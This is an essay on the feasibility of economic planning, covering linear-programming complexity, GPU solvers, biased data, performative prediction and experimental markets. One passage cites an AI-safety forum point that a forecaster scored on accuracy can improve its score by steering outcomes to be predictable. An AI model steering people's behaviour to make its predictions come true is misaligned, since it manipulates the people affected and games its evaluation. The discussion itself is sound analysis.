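Kantorovich's shop has seven machines. The statistician Cosma Shalizi worked out how long a whole economy would take in an essay on *Red Plenty*, Francis Spufford's novel about Soviet planners. As Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, explained, the best guarantee for solving a linear program was then a number of arithmetic steps proportional to

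(m + n)^1.5 × n² × log(1/ε)

where n is the number of variables, m the number of constraints and ε the error that the planner will accept. The time therefore grows roughly as n to the power 3.5. Doubling the size of the plan multiplies the time by about 11, and a thousandfold increase multiplies it by about 30 billion.

The economist Alec Nove counted 12 million distinct products in the Soviet Union of 1983, down to particular types of ball-bearing. Good commercial software could handle 12 or 13 million variables in a few minutes on a desktop computer, and Shalizi generously cut this to one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so a plan that accounts for transport needs a separate variable for each product in each place. With only a thousand places there are 12 billion variables, and because solving time grows much faster than the number of variables, one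 second becomes 30 billion seconds, or about a thousand years.

He also considered ways to reduce the computation. Accepting a less accurate answer saves little, because the computing time depends on the error only through its logarithm. Going from an error of one part in a million to one part in a thousand only halves the time. Calculating only the prices, and leaving the quantities to the factories, is as hard as calculating the plan. Splitting the plan into independent pieces would help enormously, but every piece uses labour, so the pieces aren't independent. If the planners ignored the connections and gave each piece to its own processor, each processor would look much like a firm, and the mismatches between their plans would look like the disorder of a market.

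Fixed costs make a plan harder to compute. A linear program assumes that the ten-thousandth nappy takes the same resources as the first, but a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and a tank of fuel however few people are on board. Linear and similar problems are manageable because any mixture of two workable plans is also workable. If one plan includes the flight and another does not, an equal mixture contains half a flight, which is impossible. Problems with fixed costs are therefore non-convex, and no general-purpose method solves non-convex problems efficiently. Shalizi noted that fixed costs also undermine the theorems that show markets are efficient, so this difficulty doesn't favour either planning or markets.

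### Cockshott's procedure

Readers replied that the computer scientist Paul Cockshott had already shown the calculation to be feasible in *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* (1990). He pointed out that a table of how much of each product goes into making every other is almost empty, since a product has perhaps a hundred direct inputs, not millions. He also gave up finding the exact optimum. Planners first set an output goal for every product, and the program then tries to come close to all the goals at once.

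He measured closeness with a "harmony" score. A product that exactly meets its goal scores zero. One that falls short by a fraction s scores −s², so a 10% shortfall costs 0.01 and a 40% shortfall costs 0.16. A surplus earns only a little. Several small shortages are therefore better than one large one. The program starts by scattering the available stocks at random among the industries that use them, and then works as follows:

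1. Find the input that limits each industry's output.
2. Move whatever an industry can't use, given that limit, into a common reserve.
3. Score each product and work out the average.
4. Sort the industries from the worst score to the best.
5. Hand out the reserve, starting with the worst, to bring each industry up to the average.
6. Scale down the industries above the average, and put the inputs this releases into the reserve.
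7. Repeat the last two steps until the total hardly improves.

The program makes all these transfers in the computer before anything moves in the real economy. Sorting N industries takes steps proportional to N log N, and the other work in each round is proportional to N times the number of inputs per product. For a million products with a hundred inputs each, Cockshott estimated a total of 10 to 100 billion steps. Distinguishing a thousand places, which multiplies Shalizi's time by 30 billion, would multiply Cockshott's by little more than a thousand.

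He tested the program on invented economies of up to 3,750 industries, and the running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of industries. The first version left usable inputs idle. He fixed this by raising all the targets at the start and then gradually lowering them. On a problem with a known solution, the program's average score was −0.0089 when it should have been zero.

Shalizi replied in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012) that this was a different and much easier problem. Once planners have fixed how much of everything they want and a single method for making each thing, they only have to solve linear equations, and quick methods for that have existed since the early nineteenth century. They have skipped choosing what to make and how to make it. He called it "preposterously optimistic" to think that solving the equations was the hard part.

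Shalizi was a little unfair in describing Cockshott as calculating what resources a plan would need, since the 1990 program allocates limited stocks and determines which goals to miss. But Shalizi's main objection is right. Cockshott assumed one technology per product, as he said in a footnote, so his program couldn't represent the machine shop that Kantorovich started from, where the same part could be made on a milling machine or a turret lathe. Planners can't solve this by telling everyone to use the most efficient method, because which method is most efficient depends on how scarce each input is.

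### Solvers in 2026

In 1975 Kantorovich reported solutions to problems with up to hundreds of thousands of variables. Shalizi put the figure for 2012 at 12 or 13 million. By 2026 a general-purpose solver had handled a problem about a thousand times larger than that, mainly because programmers had adopted a different kind of method.

Shalizi's formula is for "interior-point" methods, which solve a large system of equations at every step. Newer solvers, such as Google's PDLP, take many steps that each need little computation. At each step, the program uses a set of trial prices to expand the products worth more than their inputs and cut back those worth less. It then raises the price of any input that the new plan overuses. A step requires little more than one pass through the non-zero entries in C for the quantities and another for the prices, which graphics processors (GPUs) do very fast.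 This is close to what Lange wanted his planning board to do in the 1930s, except that the solver's shortages occur only in the calculation.

In *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale*, Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck (2026) spread the method over many machines. Eight GPUs solved a problem with 1.185 billion variables, built from the positions of 100 million stars, in about ten minutes. PDLP had taken 21 hours to solve it on an ordinary 32-core computer. Their largest problem had 13.6 billion variables, slightly more than Shalizi's hypothetical plan has. They solved it in about 32 minutes on 76 GPUs, nearly all of them models from 2017 and 2018. A separate check found that the solution met every condition to within one part in a million.

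A problem of the size that Shalizi expected to take a thousand years took half an hour, about 16 million times faster. Faster chips explain only a small part of this, since doubling every eighteen months for fourteen years gives a factor of about 650. The rest came from the new method, from using many processors at once, and from the problem itself, which was easier than a national plan would be.

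Deza and colleagues generated that problem artificially to model 34 commodities moving from factories through warehouses to five stores. It has only 2 million constraints and about 3 non-zero entries per variable. A plan for 12 million products in a thousand places would have something like 12 billion constraints, one for each product in each place. If each product had a hundred inputs, the plan would have 1.2 trillion non-zero entries, about 30 times as many as the artificial problem. The program stores each entry in 24 bytes, so the table would take up 29 terabytes. That would fill the memory of about 190 of the largest GPUs in the study, an amount of hardware that is easy to find in 2026.

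The number of rounds such a plan would take is harder to estimate. The 13.6-billion-variable problem needed 4,600. A heat-source location problem with only 32 million variables needed 935,040 rounds and eight hours on eight GPUs, and the solver failed on a harder version of the same size. Moving data between processors can also cancel the benefit of adding more of them. On one shipping problem, four GPUs took slightly longer than one to complete the same number of rounds. A linear plan for a whole country might therefore take hours or weeks, or the solver might never reach a solution. The study doesn't include a problem of that kind, but size alone is no longer a reason to conclude that solving one would take centuries.

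Companies already solve very large planning problems of a special kind. *Large-Scale Regularized Matching on GPU Clusters* (Rahmattalabi, Dexter and colleagues, 2026) describes LinkedIn's DuaLip solver, which matches users with items such as advertisements. The largest test had 100 million users, 10,000 items and a billion non-zero entries. One user's matches affect another's only through the totals for each item, so the processors need to exchange little data. This is the near-independence that Shalizi said an economy lacks. *D-PDLP* (2026), a solver that doesn't rely on such structure, was far quicker on the smaller tests, taking 4.5 seconds where DuaLip took 21 minutes, but it ran out of memory on the largest. All these tests used synthetic data because, according to the *DuaLip-GPU Technical Report* (2026), suitable public data are scarce.

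LinkedIn's engineers also had to deal with the fact that a small change in the data can produce a very different optimal plan. Overnight changes are a nuisance in advertising and would be much worse in factories. The engineers add a penalty term that limits how far the plan can move between runs, which makes it somewhat less optimal.

Fixed costs remain an obstacle. Two of the benchmark problems in Deza and colleagues' study come from planning container-ship routes, which requires whole numbers of ships. The versions that the solver handles allow fractions of a ship. Their solutions give a useful bound on how good a real plan could be, but someone still has to round 0.4 of a ship to one or none. Planners can often round sensibly when there are many ships, but this is much harder when they are deciding whether to build the only steelworks in a region.

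### Recent proposals

Shalizi's online notebook *Planned Economies* (Shalizi, 2021), which he updated in April 2025, still lists scale and the choice of objective as the two main difficulties. The planning proposals on his reading list include *Towards a New Socialism*, by Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell; *Planning from Below*, by Marta Harnecker and José Bartolomé, who propose a decentralised, participatory system; and *People's Republic of Walmart*, by Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski, who see the internal planning of giant companies as a foundation for socialism. From a quick skim, he thought Phillips and Rozworski relied on Cockshott and Cottrell on the question of complexity.

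More recent work has moved away from computing time. McAllester wants an automated economy to follow what people buy, but worries that a program designed to do this might not keep doing it as the economy changed. He gives a condition for a good plan at one moment in a linear model, and leaves open how to reach such a plan.

Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, compared a simulated planner with a simulated market in artificial economies with 150 sectors. The average welfare loss was 0.10 under the planner and 0.31 under the market. He explains why this is not evidence for planning, and his reasons make the comparison very weak evidence in general. Only the planner could use the table of which industries supply which. In a typical run, 41% of sectors had no firms. The program also fixed the planner's violations of people's rights at zero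 by assumption.

### The weights in the objective

A solver needs the list v before it can start. To see how much depends on it, suppose that Kantorovich's shop sells its two parts separately, and that a second part is worth one ruble. The best plan then depends on what a first part is worth:

| Value of a first part (rubles) | First parts made | Second parts made |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.50 | 0 | 230 |
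| 1.50 to 2.00 | 60 | 140 |
| 2.00 to 2.67 | 90 | 80 |
| Above 2.67 | 120 | 0 |

Each of these plans is optimal for its own weights, so computation alone can't determine which to choose. Kantorovich usually avoided the question by fixing the proportions in advance, such as one of the first part for each of the second, but somebody still has to choose those proportions.

A firm can plan to maximize profit. Shalizi argued that a whole economy can't, because planners who set the prices would also be setting the profit. And nobody has real opinions about the relative worth of 12 million products in a thousand places. Citizens could vote on a summary of the plan, but officials would have to fill in the details, which also involve value judgements.

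The best available answer is to let shoppers' purchases set the weights. Planners would sell consumer goods at whatever prices cleared the shelves, put those prices into v, and let the solver work out the value of steel and lathes. Lange expected socialist countries to keep a market in consumer goods, and McAllester builds his model on one. He accepts that the rich would influence these prices more than the poor, and suggests that prices would reflect people's values better if everyone had the same basic income. With that change, the scheme seems to meet most of Shalizi's objection for goods such as nappies and towels.

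The scheme doesn't help with flood defences, which nobody buys individually, or with large investments. Lange himself pointed out that building a television industry creates the demand for television sets, so current prices are a poor guide to whether to build one. He left such decisions to political judgement. The scheme also keeps much of the market. When a reader suggested giving people tokens to exchange for goods, Shalizi answered that he couldn't see how this differed from a market.

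### Data that is honest and up to date

The solver also needs C and x, which requires current data on every production method and every stock. In 1939 Kantorovich considered this a minor problem. He wrote that any well-run enterprise would already have the figures, and that errors would cancel out over many decisions. If you pick the larger of two eggs, you may get a rotten one, but if you pick the 500 largest out of 1,000, you are very unlikely to do badly overall.

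By 1975 he was less sure. He said in his Nobel lecture that data often contained large errors or didn't exist because nobody had needed them before, and that national planning still had no effective and generally accepted form. Success would depend on giving people a personal interest in reporting correctly, which was "not an easy job either". *Soviet Mathematics and Economic Theory in the Past Century* (2024) reports that censorship also restricted study of the actual state of the economy, and that most of the mathematical work stayed remote from practice.

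The argument about eggs works for random mistakes but fails when people have a reason to err in one direction, as Soviet factories did when they hid capacity. Shalizi thought that planners could cope with unbiased errors by choosing plans that do well on average, but that there was no good mathematical remedy for lies. Some schemes reduce how much information the centre has to request. In a 1970 proposal by the economist Martin Weitzman, the centre sends out targets, a factory that can't meet its target replies with one that it could, and the centre gradually learns what is feasible. But a factory can also lie in its reply. Fernández Salguero simulated a rule that fines exaggerated reports, and found that factories did not gain by lying. He cautioned that he had tested the rule only against the kind of exaggeration he had programmed.

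A single false figure can make the plan for Kantorovich's shop much worse. Suppose the foreman of the turret lathes, wanting an easier life, reports that each lathe can make 10 first parts a day when it can make 20. On those figures the turret lathes look like the worst machines for first parts, so the best plan moves all the milling machines and the automatic lathe onto that job, which is nearly the reverse of the best arrangement. The shop finishes 67 items instead of 86, ten fewer than it would have made with no planning, and the turret lathes stand idle for part of the day. The plan would still pass every test of optimality because it is optimal for the figures the foreman reported.

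## When a forecast or rule changes the behaviour it describes

Even with reliable data and a fast computer, a planner has to announce the plan, and people may behave differently once they know about it. The damage from this reflexivity, which critics of planning often treat as fatal, depends mostly on how strongly people react, and researchers have measured that reaction in some cases.

### Merton's bank

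The sociologist Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, told a parable about the Last National Bank, a sound institution in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, and depositors queue to withdraw their money. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so the bank fails and the rumour comes true. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in a way that makes it true. A footnote mentions the opposite, the "suicidal prophecy", which leads people to act in a way that makes it false. For example, if a traffic service reports that a road is empty, drivers switch to it and the road fills up. Predictions about Halley's comet, by contrast, do not affect its orbit.

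Merton was more concerned with racial prejudice than with bank failures. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions because they saw them as strikebreakers. Many of the excluded workers could find no other jobs, so they took the strikers' places, which seemed to prove the unionists right. Merton's evidence was that Black strikebreaking had almost disappeared in industries whose unions had begun to admit Black members. This is roughly the right test, because a belief is self-fulfilling only if a different belief would have produced a different result (Biggs 2011, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*).

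The evidence is weaker for Merton's parable of a sound bank ruined by a rumour. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, used language models to search old newspapers and found 3,984 runs on individual American banks between 1863 and 1934. Among the weakest tenth of banks, judged by their balance sheets, 59% of those that suffered a run failed. Banks in the strongest tenth seldom failed after a run. Of 53 runs that newspapers blamed on misinformation or confusion, the closest match to Merton's rumour, only 11% ended in failure, and the banks that failed were weak or fraudulent. Sound banks survived by paying out, borrowing from other banks, raising money from their owners, or suspending withdrawals while an examiner checked the books.

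Newspapers may be less willing to call a rumour baseless after the bank has failed, so the 11% could be too low. A run can also determine when a weak bank fails, since an insolvent bank may stay open for some time if nobody panics. But false rumours don't seem to have caused many healthy banks to fail.

### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

Governments run into the same problem when they turn a statistical pattern into a rule. In the 1970s several central banks set targets for the money supply because it had moved predictably with the rest of the economy, but the patterns then broke down. In an account reposted on a blog as *Goodhart's Law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls that the oil shock and other upheavals of 1973–74 explained some of this, but that the worst breakdowns seemed to affect the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney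 in 1975 he joked that any observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", a remark that became known as Goodhart's law.

Suppose a central bank limits the growth of deposits because deposits and spending have always risen together. Commercial banks that want to keep lending can raise money in forms the limit doesn't cover. Deposits then stay on target while spending rises, and the old pattern disappears. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, points out that the pattern was real but depended on the institutions that existed when statisticians collected the data. Soviet factories gamed their output targets in a similar way.

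Patterns can also fail when nobody evades anything. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a relation estimated under one policy need not hold under another, because people's behaviour depends partly on the policy they expect. Suppose that, in percentages,

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

While inflation varies around 2%, people expect 2%, and an economist who plots the data will find that unemployment equals 7 − 0.5 × inflation. By that equation, 6% inflation would cut unemployment to 4%. But if the government keeps inflation at 6% year after year, people come to expect it and ask for wages to match, and unemployment goes back to 6%. The equation was accurate under the old policy, but its constant was 7 only because people expected 2% inflation.

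Lucas's argument doesn't determine how large the error will be. If a policy change is small or brief, people may not revise their expectations much, and the old equation may still be good enough.

### A forecast that allows for its own effect

In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, later one of the founders of game theory, concluded that correct economic forecasting was impossible because people react to published forecasts (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*). In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and independently the economist Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can be correct even when people react to it.

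The argument is easiest to follow with a drawing. The horizontal axis of a square shows every possible forecast from 0 to 100, and the vertical axis shows the outcome that would follow if the forecaster published it. Forecast and outcome are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. Any unbroken curve that runs from the left edge to the right edge inside the square starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so it must touch the diagonal somewhere. At that point, people's reaction to the published figure produces exactly that figure. Mathematicians call this a fixed point.

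Suppose a council forecasts how many cars will come to a small beach on Sunday, and people dislike crowds:

cars = 80 − 0.5 × forecast

If the council forecasts 80 cars, only 40 come, and if it forecasts none, 80 come. If it forecasts 53.3, an average of 53.3 come. For any rule of the form outcome = a + b × forecast, the fixed point, where the outcome equals the forecast, is a/(1 − b), provided b isn't 1.

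The 1954 proof requires the outcome to change smoothly with the forecast, without jumps. Suppose everyone regards 50 cars as crowded, so that 80 cars come if the forecast is below 50 and 20 come otherwise. Then no single forecast is correct. Richard Henshel thought smooth reactions were so rare in society that the 1954 result hardly ever applied, according to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023). That seems too strong for large crowds, whose members react at different thresholds, but it is a fair worry about small groups such as a cabinet or a cartel.

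The forecaster also has to find the fixed point. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that this requires knowing the whole reaction to the forecast, including how far people believe it, so a correct forecast may exist without the forecaster ever finding it. The council needs to know how much local drivers dislike crowds, the kind of scattered knowledge Hayek said planners lack. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in markets with uncertainty, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless forecasters use only a very narrow class of data.

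Sometimes forecasters don't know which way people will react to a forecast. Simon's example was an election poll, which may draw voters to the leader or to the underdog. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues note in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that published studies differ on how strong each effect is.

### Learning from the reaction

Nearly all machine learning used to assume that a model's predictions do not affect the data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which gave the field its name, drops that assumption and examines what happens when an organisation retrains its model on new data whenever the old one stops working, as most do in practice.

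The beach council can do this without knowing anything about its visitors. Each week it publishes the number of cars that came the previous Sunday. The table shows a beach where visitors react mildly (a = 80, b = −0.5) and one where they react strongly (a = 110, b = −1.2).

| Week | Forecast, mild reaction | Cars | Forecast, strong reaction | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 40 | 60 | 38 |
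| 2 | 40 | 60 | 38 | 64.4 |
| 3 | 60 | 50 | 64.4 | 32.7 |
| 4 | 50 | 55 | 32.7 | 70.7 |

At the first beach, the forecast's distance from the fixed point halves every week, and the forecasts settle near 53.3. The second beach also has a correct forecast, 50, but the council's forecast moves further from it every week, from 10 cars away at the start to 17 by week 4.

Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if, on the data that its own use produces, no other model would do better. Retraining a stable model gives the same model back. They proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

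ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes by one unit. The loss is the penalty for errors, γ is its minimum curvature as the model changes, and β is the most its slope can change when the data change by one unit. If the condition holds, the distance to the stable model shrinks each round to at most εβ/γ of what it was. For a council that minimises squared error, γ and β are equal and ε is the size of b, so the condition holds when people's reaction is smaller than the change in the forecast. The theorem also requires γ to be above zero, but this is generally not true of large neural networks.

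Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) handle stronger reactions by training on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, they prove that this converges for a broader class of problems. At the second beach, if the council publishes the average of the last two counts from week 3 onwards, its forecasts run 51.2, 56.5, 45.4, 48.9, 53.4 and close in on 50. When people react strongly, the quick correction that defenders of steering rely on drives the forecasts apart, and a planner who also uses earlier results does better.

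Some of these methods may favour models that make the data less varied, which can increase bias, according to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field. Some researchers have added safeguards for under-represented groups.

### Accurate forecasts of bad outcomes

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data these models produce never contradict them. A different model might have produced better data, but this would go unnoticed. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) includes a toy problem in which retraining settles on the stable model with the largest possible error after deployment.

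Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster can always find forecasts that match outcomes on average, and can do so efficiently, even when people's reactions change abruptly. The forecaster does this by randomising. At the beach where everyone's cutoff is 50, the council can forecast 49 on half of Sundays and 50 on the others. The average forecast is then 49.5 and the average count is 50, but each week's forecast is off by at least 30 cars.

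Perdomo also showed that forecasts can pass every such test and still explain none of the variance. Suppose each pupil's chance of passing an exam becomes whatever the school announces. A school that announces 50% for everybody will be right, since half of them pass, but its R² is zero because every pupil gets the same forecast. If it announces 100%, everybody passes, and if it announces 0%, everybody fails. Both of these forecasts are perfect, so a school that cared only about accuracy would have no reason to prefer the one under which its pupils pass.

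Teachers' forecasts change pupils' results, but they mainly reflect differences that already exist. Biggs reviews field experiments in which researchers chose pupils at random and told their teachers that these children had unusual promise. When researchers did this at the start of the school year, the chosen pupils later scored 0.32 standard deviations higher on IQ tests than the others, so about 63% of them scored above the other group's median. Similar experiments on trainees in the Israeli army found a larger effect of 0.86 standard deviations. Outside experiments, though, teachers' expectations mostly match pupils' earlier test results, and the effects of those expectations seem to fade in later years.

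The effect gives forecasters power, whether or not they want it. The council at the first beach could forecast 120 cars and get 20, at least until people stopped believing it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to reduce a model's error. An organisation can learn, by fitting its model to people's current behaviour, or it can steer, by moving people towards behaviour that the model predicts well. A video platform does both, because it predicts what users will like and decides what they see first. A reader of *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, pointed out that scoring a forecaster on accuracy rewards both, because the forecaster can improve its score by predicting better or by making the outcome more predictable.

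An auditor who compared the platform's forecasts with what users watched would see only that the forecasts were accurate. To detect steering, she would have to change the forecasts for some users at random, as the researchers did in the classrooms, and see whether their behaviour changed too.

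## Controlled experiments on emergent order and on interventions

An economist who runs a market in a classroom already knows the facts that a planning ministry would have to collect, because she assigned them to the participants. Unlike the ministry, she can also rerun the market from the same starting conditions. She can therefore test whether people reach an outcome that nobody has told them about, and whether they reach the same one again.

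### Prices that nobody sets

Vernon Smith, an economist at Purdue University, began running such markets in 1955, mostly with students. *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (Smith, 1962) reports on ten of them. In the first, 11 buyers each received a card with the most they could pay for one unit of an imaginary good, from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. Eleven sellers received cards with the same amounts, as the least they could accept. Nobody saw anyone else's card. For a few minutes anyone could raise a hand and call out an offer, such as "Buy at $1.00", and anyone on the other side could accept it. The two then dropped out until the next round, when everybody could trade again with the same card. Economists call this a double auction because buyers and sellers both make offers.

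The theory of supply and demand predicts six trades at $2.00, since six buyers can pay $2.00 or more and six sellers can accept $2.00 or less. The people who make those trades gain $7.50 in total. The rules did not guarantee this result. If the $3.25 buyer had bought from the $3.25 seller, the $3.00 buyer from the $3.00 seller, and so on, all 22 people would have traded and nobody would have gained anything.

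Over five rounds the average price was $1.80, $1.86, $2.02, $2.03 and $2.03. In the last round there were six trades, all between people who should trade according to the theory, so the students captured the whole $7.50. This is a clear demonstration of Hayek's argument that prices can coordinate people who each know only their own circumstances. The result has also held up well. *Competitive Market Behavior* (Ikica, Jantschgi and colleagues, 2023) reports on 104 markets with more than 1,700 participants, in which prices converged after a few rounds, although early prices tended to favour buyers.

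Smith's less successful markets show what the result depends on. In one, every seller had the same $3.10 card. The price should have fallen to $3.10 but stayed about 20 cents above it, even after Smith reduced demand. The gap disappeared when he repeated the design with real money. In another market, meant to resemble a shop, only sellers could name prices. Several buyers paid too much in the first round and turned down high prices from then on, and the average price stayed below the predicted level. After a sudden rise in demand, the average price in even the steadiest group, a graduate class in economic theory, jumped to $3.68, above the new prediction of $3.45.

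Smith concluded that the market works with quite small numbers of traders as long as every offer is public and nobody colludes. *Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction* reports that market power, the ability of a few traders to move the price by holding back, also spoils the result. The price in these experiments therefore emerged, but under conditions that Smith set by writing and enforcing the rules. This is a kind of steering, though it leaves the outcome to the participants.

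### Traders who bid at random

A course on trading programs bears on how much of the result came from the traders. The economist Shyam Sunder designed it at Carnegie Mellon University after the stock market crash of 1987, which many reports blamed on computer trading. Sunder (2022) recounts in *The Importance of Structural Rationality* that the students first traded by hand, with six buyers and six sellers, and prices soon settled near the predicted range of $82 to $86. The students then wrote programs to trade for them and asked Sunder to enter one of his own.

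Sunder and his colleague Dan Gode wrote a single line of code to replace the students. A seller asked for a random amount between its cost and $200, and a buyer offered a random amount between zero and the value of the good to it. The program had no memory, and its only restriction was that it could not offer to trade at a loss. When twelve copies traded with one another, prices varied more than the students' had but also ended up close to the predicted range. The programs captured about 99% of the possible gains, the same as the students. Suspecting a bug, Gode and Sunder spent months looking for one. They found several, but none changed the result.

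Smith's cards help explain this. A buyer with the $3.25 card who bids at random up to its value will bid above $2.00 about 38% of the time. A buyer with the $2.25 card will do so 11% of the time, and one with the $1.75 card never will. The people who stand to gain most are therefore likely to trade first, although nobody arranges this. When Gode and Sunder removed the ban on loss-making offers, prices were very different from the students'.

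Gode and Sunder (1993) concluded in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure, whatever the intelligence or motivation of the traders. Other economists suggested that the result might depend on the particular costs and values in the market. Gode and Sunder then analysed a simple case mathematically and found that the expected share of gains could fall to about 80% in the worst conditions.

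This result supports the view that order can arise without a planner, but it fits less well with part of Hayek's case. He valued the judgement of the person on the spot, and the programs in this market have no need of judgement because each is given its exact cost. Anyone who could see all the cards could quickly compute the best trades. The auction removes the need to collect them, which is important but narrower than the discovery of new goods and methods that Hayek had in mind in 1968.

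Economists have observed that prices converge but have been slower to explain why. *Social welfare and price discovery in double auction markets* (2026) proves that if traders repeatedly bid their true limits, any prices and holdings that the process keeps returning to form an equilibrium. Real traders often bid less than their true limits, so the proof does not yet cover them.

### Bubbles

In Smith's 1962 markets, nobody could buy a unit to resell it. Share markets allow resale, so the price somebody will pay depends on what she expects others to pay later. *Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets* (Smith, Suchanek and Williams, 1988) reports price bubbles in 14 of 22 experiments with such a market.

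A share in these experimental markets lasts for 15 periods and pays a dividend that averages 24 cents in each. It is therefore worth $3.60 at the start, $3.36 after one period and 24 cents in the last. The experimenters announce this value before every period, which leaves very little room for confusion. *Stock Market Bubbles in the Laboratory*, Porter and Smith's review of 72 experiments, reports that first-time traders still typically pushed prices to two or three times the dividend value, and that the price nearly always crashed by the end. Business owners, middle managers and professional share dealers did no better than students on their first try, and a group of business people from Tucson produced one of the worst bubbles.

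The participants could not forecast these bubbles, even though the experimenters paid for the best predictions of the next period's price. The average prediction missed every jump and turning point and caught up one period late. A simple statistical rule, based on the number of bids minus the number of offers in the previous period, often did better, though its explained variance ranged from almost nothing (0.04) to a respectable 0.63.

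Researchers also tried remedies that experts had proposed for real stock markets. The table gives the results for first-time traders. The swing is how far prices moved around the dividend value, as a multiple of a share's initial value.

| Change to the market | Experiments | Average swing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 1.21 |
| Traders may sell shares they don't own yet | 4 | 1.61 |
| Traders may buy with borrowed money | 2 | 3.64 |
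| Limit on price changes between periods | 2 | 2.51 |
| Fee of 10 cents each for buyer and seller | 2 | 0.73 |

Swings were larger under limits on price changes, which expert advisory groups had recommended to prevent crashes. Two experiments are far too few to settle the matter, but they do not support the recommendation. Adding well-informed traders to a first-time group did not help either. Three graduate students who had read the 1988 paper sold into the rising market until they reached their limit in period 11, but the wave of buying continued.

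Experience did reduce the swings. When the same people traded together a second time, the average swing fell to 0.75, and the third time it fell to 0.10. Changing the auction format can also work, since one alternative has kept prices near the dividend value even among beginners. This evidence fits Popper's idea of piecemeal engineering quite well. The remedies that sounded sensible often failed, but someone who could try several and watch the results would have found one that worked.

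### Eight copies of one music market

Smith's markets mostly ended at the same price each time he ran them. In other settings the outcome changes from run to run, and sociologists have measured how much. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts set up a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked.

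The site assigned visitors at random to one of two conditions. In the independent condition, they saw only the names of the bands and songs. In the other, the site divided them at random into eight "worlds" and also showed them how often earlier visitors in their own world had downloaded each song. All download counts started at zero. A song's share of downloads in the independent condition measured its quality, meaning its appeal to this audience when nobody knew what others had chosen.

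Salganik and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song has the same share of downloads and approaches 1 if a single song has nearly all of them. They measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's share between every pair of worlds. For example, a song with 5% of the downloads in one world and 1% in another has a difference of 4 percentage points. Some difference would arise by chance even without any influence, so they also split the independent visitors into two random halves a thousand times and measured the gap between the halves.

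Popularity was more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent condition, and success was less predictable. A second experiment listed the songs in a single column, ranked by downloads, which made other people's choices harder to ignore. Inequality and unpredictability both rose. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. Watts later wrote in the *New York Times* that "Lockdown", which ranked 26th of 48 for quality, came first in one world and 40th in another.

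The listeners in the eight worlds were alike and the songs were identical, so a forecaster could not have used more facts about either to predict in which world "Lockdown" would become a hit. This result is the best experimental support for the claim that detailed forecasts of complex social systems fail, and it is also relevant to the limits of explained variance in prediction contests. But it applies to forecasts made before release. Someone who could see the first few hundred downloads in a world could probably guess much better, and a record company can wait for early sales before deciding what to promote.

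*Leading the Herd Astray*, a 2008 follow-up by Salganik and Watts with 12,207 participants, tested whether someone who controlled the rankings could choose the hit songs. The experimenters inverted the true ranking, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs the false ranking became true over time, as in Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy. The experimenters could therefore steer the market, but the very best songs recovered, the link between appeal and popularity grew weaker, and people downloaded fewer songs overall.

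The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt argues in *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* that false leads of this kind usually shrink. If a poor song has 60% of the downloads but only half of newcomers choose it, its share falls until it equals the proportion of newcomers choosing it. The level at which this happens depends on how strongly people copy one another, and with strong enough copying a poor song could keep its lead permanently.

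### Small effects on many people

Field experiments on steering behaviour have grown very large. In a megastudy, researchers test many interventions at once on the same population with the same measure of success. *Megastudies Improve the Impact of Applied Behavioural Science* (2021), by Katherine Milkman and her colleagues, introduced the term. The researchers tested 54 four-week exercise programmes, designed by thirty scientists, on 61,293 members of an American gym chain. About 45% of the programmes produced a statistically significant increase in weekly visits, of between 9% and 27%. The best one gave small rewards for coming back after a missed workout. Only 8% of the programmes had an effect that was still measurable after the four weeks.

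Outside judges could not predict which programmes would do best. The same was true in a later megastudy of 689,693 Walmart pharmacy customers, who received one of 22 sets of text messages about flu vaccination or none. The messages raised vaccination by an average of 2 percentage points. The most effective set told people that a vaccine was "waiting for you", and neither experts nor members of the public predicted that it would do best. These results cast doubt on planning campaigns by intuition. However, the measured effect of the top programme out of 54 is probably due partly to luck, so it will tend to have a somewhat smaller effect when adopted.

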